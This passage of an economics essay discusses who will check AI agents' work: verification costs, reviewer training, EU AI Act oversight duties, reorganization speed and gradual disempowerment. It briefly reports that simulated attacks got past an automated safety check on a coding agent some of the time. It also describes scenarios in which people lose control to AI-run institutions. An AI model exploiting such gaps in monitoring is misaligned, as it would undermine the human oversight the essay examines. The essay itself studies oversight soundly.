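Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this problem will get worse. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep pushing down the cost of automating a task, whereas checking the result takes human time and often a long wait to see how things turn out. They therefore expect a growing gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check. Their theory sorts work into four zones, shown here with examples added for illustration:

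| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: matching an invoice to an order | Runaway risk zone: rewriting a large company's software |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone: cooking a restaurant meal | Pure tacit zone: building trust between two rival teams |

The top right zone is the dangerous one. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms there will find it profitable to use agents' work unchecked, because other people bear part of the cost of mistakes. In simplified form, a firm saves money by checking if:

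chance of an error × loss from it × share of the loss that the firm bears > cost of the check

Suppose 2% of an agent's reports are wrong, each error causes $5,000 of damage, the firm bears $1,000 of that, and a $30 check would catch every error. Skipping the check costs the firm an average of $20 per report, which is less than $30, so the firm skips it. But the total damage averages $100 per report, so the check would have been worth making.

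If the agent improves until it is wrong only 0.4% of the time, the average damage per task, counting everyone affected, falls to $20, and skipping a $30 check makes sense for society too. The argument that too much work goes unchecked holds only if agents take on longer and riskier tasks faster than they become reliable, and nobody has measured whether this is happening across an economy.

The argument also assumes that checking will continue to require a lot of human effort. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month while roughly doubling the number they approved without comment, which is consistent with a fixed supply of human attention. But Anthropic's automated check did far better than people at spotting dangerous commands. Those are relatively easy to recognize, whereas a program that judges whether new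 software does what a customer wanted needs information about what the customer wanted. The human effort that checking requires may therefore fall quickly for one kind of error and hardly at all for another.

Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI gives false confidence, because the two share blind spots. In Anthropic's experiment, people seemed to share the program's blind spots too, so human checkers may be less independent than Catalini and colleagues assume.

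A firm also has more reason to check agents' work when it bears more of the loss from errors. A software company pays for many of its own bugs in lost customers and repair work, so it has more reason to check than Michigan's unemployment agency had. That incentive is weaker when a flaw exposes the data of people who never chose its product.

### Where future checkers come from

Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of people who can check AI agents' work to shrink as well. They describe a *missing junior loop*, in which firms automate the routine work that used to turn juniors into experts, and a *codifier's curse*, in which experts write down what they know and the record becomes training data for the AI that replaces them.

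The loop occurs only if AI leads firms to hire fewer juniors, which researchers still dispute, and if people can learn to check work only by doing it. The accounting firm whose staff forgot how to handle fixed assets supports the second assumption. In software, juniors who rely heavily on AI may struggle to understand the code they have produced, according to a Scientific American article. But a junior who reviews, breaks and repairs code might learn as much as one who writes it, and nobody has followed a group of programmers who trained with AI long enough to find out.

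In *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo model how training could break down. They assume that trainees can't afford to pay cash for their training, so they do routine work in exchange. For example, a junior accountant may take up $80,000 of senior colleagues' time while doing routine work worth $100,000 more than her wages. If AI cuts that surplus to $50,000, the firm loses $30,000 by training her.

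AI can also make trained accountants more productive, which gives a trainee more reason to accept low pay while she learns. The apprenticeship that Garicano and Rayo describe survives if this second effect is strong enough compared with the first. The trainee still has to live on her wages, which limits how much pay she can give up.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) describes how juniors learn hard-to-describe skills by working with experts and later pass them on. A firm that automates an entry-level job doesn't count the loss to the workers that junior would have taught 20 years later. In Ide's model, competing firms therefore automate too much entry-level work, even when each makes a sound decision for itself. Ide roughly estimates that AI could lower long-run growth in US output per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year, which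 would leave output per person 1.5% to 10% lower after 30 years than it would otherwise be.

In Garicano and Rayo's model, the apprentice can't pay for her training, so a loan or grant could help. In Ide's model, firms would need an incentive to consider later generations, such as a subsidy for entry-level jobs. Ide also finds that AI assistants can partly make up for missed learning by helping people who never acquired the skill, but they may weaken juniors' incentive to learn it.

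Any shortage of reviewers would take years to appear. A programmer whom a firm decided not to hire in 2024 might have become a senior reviewer around 2030. Until then, the firm's existing reviewers can cover the gap, and its accounts will record only the saved salary.

### Getting more out of limited attention

The most common response so far is to have AI review the work. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Claude Code's automated check with simulated attacks, the check missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These attacks were harder to spot than ordinary mistakes. A firm could also use a reviewer model from a different developer, which might make it less likely that the agent and the reviewer miss the same errors.

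Firms can also have people read a random sample carefully instead of glancing at everything. Suppose Ford's agent made 1,000 supplier payments a month and got 1% of them wrong. A clerk who thoroughly checked 50 would have a 39% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and one who checked 200 would have an 87% chance. Sampling can reveal a recurring fault within a month or two, but it cannot stop a particular bad payment. It is also less likely to catch rare errors. If only one payment in 1,000 were wrong, checking 200 would have an 18% chance of finding an error. It makes sense to check every large payment and sample the small ones.

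Catalini and colleagues want the law to make firms liable for the damage their agents do. A firm that had to pay for the whole $5,000 error in the example would gain by making the $30 check. They also expect insurers to insure agents' work, which would give insurers a reason to inspect how firms check it. Liability works only if victims can find out that an agent harmed them and prove it. The people Michigan's system falsely accused waited nine years for a settlement.

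Catalini and colleagues propose replacing the lost training with simulated practice, in which AI gives juniors realistic cases faster than real work could. Pilots already train with simulations, but refresher courses did not seem to help them with puzzling instrument failures, so simulated practice probably has to include unfamiliar faults. Firms would also have to pay for this practice, whereas juniors used to learn by doing billable work.

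A firm could also design jobs around checking the work of AI agents. Catalini and colleagues describe a "sandwich" in which people decide what they want, machines do the work, and people verify the result and take responsibility for it. They warn that the verifying will fall to a shrinking number of experts. The evidence on approvals suggests giving these people a few substantial decisions, such as whether to accept a plan, instead of hundreds of small ones, and moving them to other work before their attention fades. Keeping some of the work for people would also help, since reviewers who only review will gradually lose the skill they need to review well.

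Managers need to know whether human review works. He et al. recommend setting targets for how much work is reviewed and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish measures of how well they oversee their agents.

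### The European duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore its output, stop it, and stay alert to the temptation to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the organizations that use these systems to appoint competent overseers.

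These duties do not yet apply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They start on December 2, 2027, for AI in sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. They start on August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

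A European version of Michigan's fraud system would probably fall under the Act, but most coding agents would not. The Act also sets no minimum time per case and no test of how many errors an overseer catches. An employer could appoint a trained reviewer with full authority, give that person far more cases than anyone could read, and still reasonably argue that it had complied with Article 26.

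## Whether the historical pattern applies to AI agents

Organizations redesigned work within seven years of adopting a machine in the cases where researchers could date both events, though some machines took decades to spread through an economy. Some researchers expect AI agents to follow the same course, because reorganizing is slow whatever the machine can do. Others expect faster change, because agents can use the software a firm already has and could do some of the reorganizing themselves. If the second group is right, firms have much less time to work out who will check the agents.

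### One decision or the whole system

*AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) models a firm that makes two decisions and can use AI for one of them. A retailer, for example, decides what to recommend to each customer and what to keep in stock. Without AI, it recommends its best-seller to everyone and stocks plenty of it. With AI, it can predict what each customer wants, but its warehouse still stocks the best-seller.

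How much this matters depends on how closely the two decisions are linked. A *modular* firm still earns something from one decision when the other goes wrong. At Amazon, a customer may buy a recommended product that isn't the best match because it is in stock and convenient. But StitchFix sends customers clothes they can return, so it earns money only if it picks the right item and has it in stock.

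Suppose the best-seller suits half the customers. In the modular firm, a right recommendation is worth $6 and having the expected item in stock is worth $4. In the closely linked firm, a customer is worth $15 if both decisions are right and nothing otherwise. Telling the warehouse about an unusual recommendation costs $1.

| Average value per customer | Modular firm | Closely linked firm |
|---|---|---|
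| No AI | $7.00 | $7.50 |
| AI recommends, warehouse unchanged | $8.00 | $7.50 |
| AI recommends, warehouse follows | $9.50 | $14.50 |

The closely linked firm gains nothing from AI alone but nearly doubles its earnings if it also changes the warehouse, so the two changes are complementary. According to IET's *The AI revolution may take longer than you think*, Goldfarb calls putting AI into an unchanged workflow a "point solution". In a "system solution", the firm builds a new workflow around AI, as FazeShift did for collecting payments.

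Agrawal and colleagues note that building a new organization takes time, which helps explain why technologies like electricity spread slowly. But their model leaves out time, and firms in it can pay for better communication. They also point out that predictions are easier to pass on when a machine has made them. If agents could carry messages between departments at almost no cost, then under the same model, firms would have a reason to reorganize sooner.

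### Bresnahan's objection to counting tasks

Many forecasts start from *exposure*, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do. Others extrapolate from past automation. Jones and Tonetti, for example, estimate how much American growth came from automating tasks and use the result to simulate the effects of AI.

The economist Timothy Bresnahan objects that computers mostly changed whole systems of production. In *Adoption of New Information and Communications Technologies in the Workplace Today*, Bresnahan and Yin (2017) use *coinvention* to mean the improvements that firms must invent for themselves before a new technology is worth much to them. Few large firms still employ clerks to look up balances and write bills, but Bresnahan and Yin argue that saving those wages was a minor benefit compared with gaining a database that managers could use to improve their decisions. Similarly, Uber's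 software took over the dispatcher's work, but Uber also cut the time drivers waited between fares and had drivers and passengers rate each other.

Bresnahan extended the argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021). By then, AI that matched products to consumers was earning companies hundreds of billions of dollars without replacing people in particular tasks, since shops had never employed people to rearrange the window for each passer-by. Bresnahan expects AI to replace people the way earlier computers did, as firms slowly move to systems that need less labor.

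If he is right, measures of exposure can either understate or overstate how much work people lose. At Ford, such a measure would have counted comparing documents as a task for the computer and investigating mismatches as a task for people. But Ford changed the process so that most mismatches never arose, and the investigators lost their work too. In another firm, clerks may keep doing tasks a computer could do because nobody has changed the system around them.

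Bresnahan's account doesn't fit all of the history. Dial equipment took over a task from telephone operators, and software took over reading the amounts on Cabot Bank's checks. Bresnahan and Yin accept that computers replaced people this way in some routine office work. The AI that Bresnahan described in 2021 did different work from today's coding agents, which write code that programmers would otherwise write. Still, developers with agents produced far more code but only slightly more finished software, which supports his point that a firm gains little from speeding up one task.

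Bresnahan and Yin also found that firms begin with the easy cases. Credit card companies could add better predictions to their fraud detection without changing much else, because the old systems already worked with probabilities. Harder changes took years or even decades of experiments, which managers and professionals had to design. Their 2017 claim that no program could work out how to reorganize a company's workers, customers and suppliers was reasonable at the time. Whether agents can now do part of that work is one of the main points in dispute.

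### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that people and institutions will determine how quickly AI changes society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but slow. In a talk based on the essay, Narayanan said the changes would take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarizes. Researchers invent a method, developers turn it into a product, people and firms start to use it, and then organizations, laws and norms change to suit it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models will not remove the barriers at the later stages. For instance, air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are plain.

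This view doesn't depend on AI ceasing to improve, so whether a new model breaks records or disappoints is not evidence either way. But Narayanan and Kapoor did make some predictions about AI's abilities, including that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes a separate comparison in which ten professional forecasters still led the ten best bots, but by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

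*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that adoption is slow where safety is at stake and that a capable model can still be unreliable, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's impact. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such disputes, describes a similar split. People who expect rapid change say that AI is spreading much faster than electricity did, and that the main question is what happens once AI is far more capable. People who expect slow change reply that opening an account is a much smaller change than rebuilding a company around AI.

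So far, the data support that reply. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow" because workers use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it.

The economy may take decades to reorganize around agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but each company that adopts them could do so in two or three years, the time a telephone exchange took to prepare for dial service. Its managers would then have only that long to decide who checks the agents.

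### Why agents could be faster

AT&T had to print new directories and replace telephones before customers could dial their own calls. An AI agent can log in to the software a company already has, and an employee can change its instructions by typing a sentence.

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. They argue that firms may reorganize around agents sooner than they did around electric motors, because trying a new workflow costs little and doesn't require a new building. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Between March 1 and June 11, the share of users whose agents followed *skills*, which are saved instructions for a repeated task, rose from 5.4% to 26.6%.

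OpenAI's own staff went much further than its customers:

| In mid-June 2026 | Users in other organizations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's share of AI output, compared with ChatGPT | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 67.4% | 10.7% |

OpenAI released Codex in April 2025, so its staff switched within about 14 months. Johnston and colleagues, some of whom work for OpenAI, say the company is unusually favorable to adoption because employees know the models well and can use as much AI as they like. They also reason that if adoption depended only on model quality, usage would be similar everywhere. The gap suggests that something in the other organizations is holding agents back, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Neither column shows whether anyone changed departments or reporting lines.

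Agents might also do part of the reorganizing, for example by writing new procedures or connecting two databases. That would have helped AT&T more than MacroMed, where the obstacle was what workers believed about productivity. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) distinguishes a task's technical difficulty from its organizational difficulty, such as finding out who holds the relevant knowledge or who can sign off on a decision. A group of agents with different roles and authority would face the same organizational problems. Faster work may make these problems worse, because decisions that used to come up once a week could come up every hour.

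### What agents could do by late 2026

Agents have improved much faster than the older machines did. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

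In the same month, the research group Epoch AI graded six recent models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center.

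The two tests may have produced different results partly because freelance work is modular. A client has already separated the project from the rest of the business and written down what is needed, whereas an employee has to know what colleagues will do with the result. But Epoch is one small organization with its own standards, so its results might not apply to an accounts department.

Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will advance. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve quickly enough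 to surpass every human expert before 2029.

A major reason for Patel's forecast was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. A mathematician can check a proof without anybody else changing how they work, so this progress is better evidence of what AI can do than of how soon a company could reorganize. But even the date Erdil estimates is only 14 years away, far less time than AT&T took to convert all its exchanges.

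Rapid improvement could also lead firms to delay reorganizing. If an agent that succeeds on 40% of projects today might succeed on 80% next year, managers may put off a redesign they would soon have to redo.

### New firms that never reorganize

A firm that has never had an accounts department doesn't need to redesign one. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, show how such firms could change employment suddenly. In their model, people and AI agents have two kinds of ability. *Competence* is skill at tasks such as coding, and *coordination* is how well they work with others. Coordination determines the best size for a firm. In their main example:

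best size = 1.75 / (1 − average coordination) − 1

A firm with average coordination of 0.75 does best with six members, and one with 0.95 does best with 34. At 1 or above there is no best size, because a bigger firm always produces more per member.

Imas and colleagues then compare two ways AI could displace the twelve specialists in their small economy. In one, agents slowly become more competent inside a firm that also employs people, and the firm steadily cuts its specialists to zero. In the other, agents become better at coordinating with one another while all twelve specialists work in firms without AI. When the agents' coordination reaches about 0.85, firms made up only of agents become cheaper, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

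In the second case, no firm redesigned a job, so a study of the surviving firms would find no redesign lag. The people who knew how to do the work, and could have spotted the agents' mistakes, would have left with the old firms.

The model leaves out how long it takes to start a company and win customers, and Imas and colleagues describe its results as scenarios rather than forecasts. They also think agents still coordinate poorly, citing OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who in September 2026 attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to agents working together. AI startups have not yet pushed established firms out of whole industries.

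### Institutions that need fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions could stop needing people before anyone decides that they should. Firms serve people partly because they need workers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers and officials. If AI does more of the work, an institution can keep its formal rules but have less reason to respond to the people those rules were meant to protect.

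This could happen on a small scale in an office. Suppose agents prepare a company's supplier payments and a clerk approves each one. A year later the clerk checks only payments above $10,000. Then the clerk retires, and a manager who has never handled an invoice takes over the approvals. Each change was sensible, and the rules still require a person's approval, but nobody in the company can now tell whether a payment is wrong.

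Competition could push many firms the same way, and companies that employ few people might then press governments for laws that suit them. Kulveit and colleagues think that, even without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough, this could end in an existential catastrophe in which humanity permanently loses its influence over its own future. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a more direct route, in which AI takes so many jobs that people can't afford basic necessities.

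*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques the mechanisms in this scenario and a similar one, points out that such scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the long process between an invention and its effects gives people many chances to intervene, and that keeping control of AI doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. But people need authority to use those chances. Australian officials, for example, kept issuing unlawful debts for almost five years after government lawyers had warned them.

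The history of automation gives a better reason to doubt Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because new kinds of work have kept appearing. After dial service arrived, young women who would have become operators found jobs as secretaries and in restaurants. The argument depends on this process failing, and nobody has shown that it is. But a long redesign lag would not refute the argument, because a change that takes thirty years may never include a step big enough for anyone to object to.

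### Evidence that could decide between the two sides

| Question | Historical finding | Evidence for yes | Evidence for no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will established firms need years to reorganize around agents? | AT&T prepared each exchange for two to three years | Departments that adopted agents in 2026 have the same jobs in 2029 | Most have new jobs and reporting lines within a year |
| Do firms replace systems rather than tasks? | Ford stopped using invoices | Jobs change mainly where firms have rebuilt the process | Exposure predicts which jobs change, even where the process stays the same |
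| Will agents take decades to spread? | Dial service took 59 years to reach all of AT&T | Other firms still use agents far less than OpenAI does in 2030 | The gap closes within a few years |
| Will new firms replace old ones before those reorganize? | AT&T bought many independent companies and refused to connect others | AI startups take a large share of established firms' customers | They mostly sell to established firms, or those firms buy them |
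| Could institutions stop needing people? | New jobs for women offset the loss of operators' jobs | People's share of income keeps falling, and fewer staff can overrule the machines | New work appears as fast as agents take over the old work |

A company could test part of this before 2030. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) describes an experiment that changes the agents and the workflow separately and then together. Suppose a department handles 100 invoices a day, and better agents alone would raise this to 110, a new workflow alone to 105, and both together to 180. Most of the gain would then depend on reorganizing, as Agrawal and colleagues' model predicts for closely linked firms. If better agents alone raised the number to 170, the company could get nearly all the benefit without changing its jobs or reporting lines.
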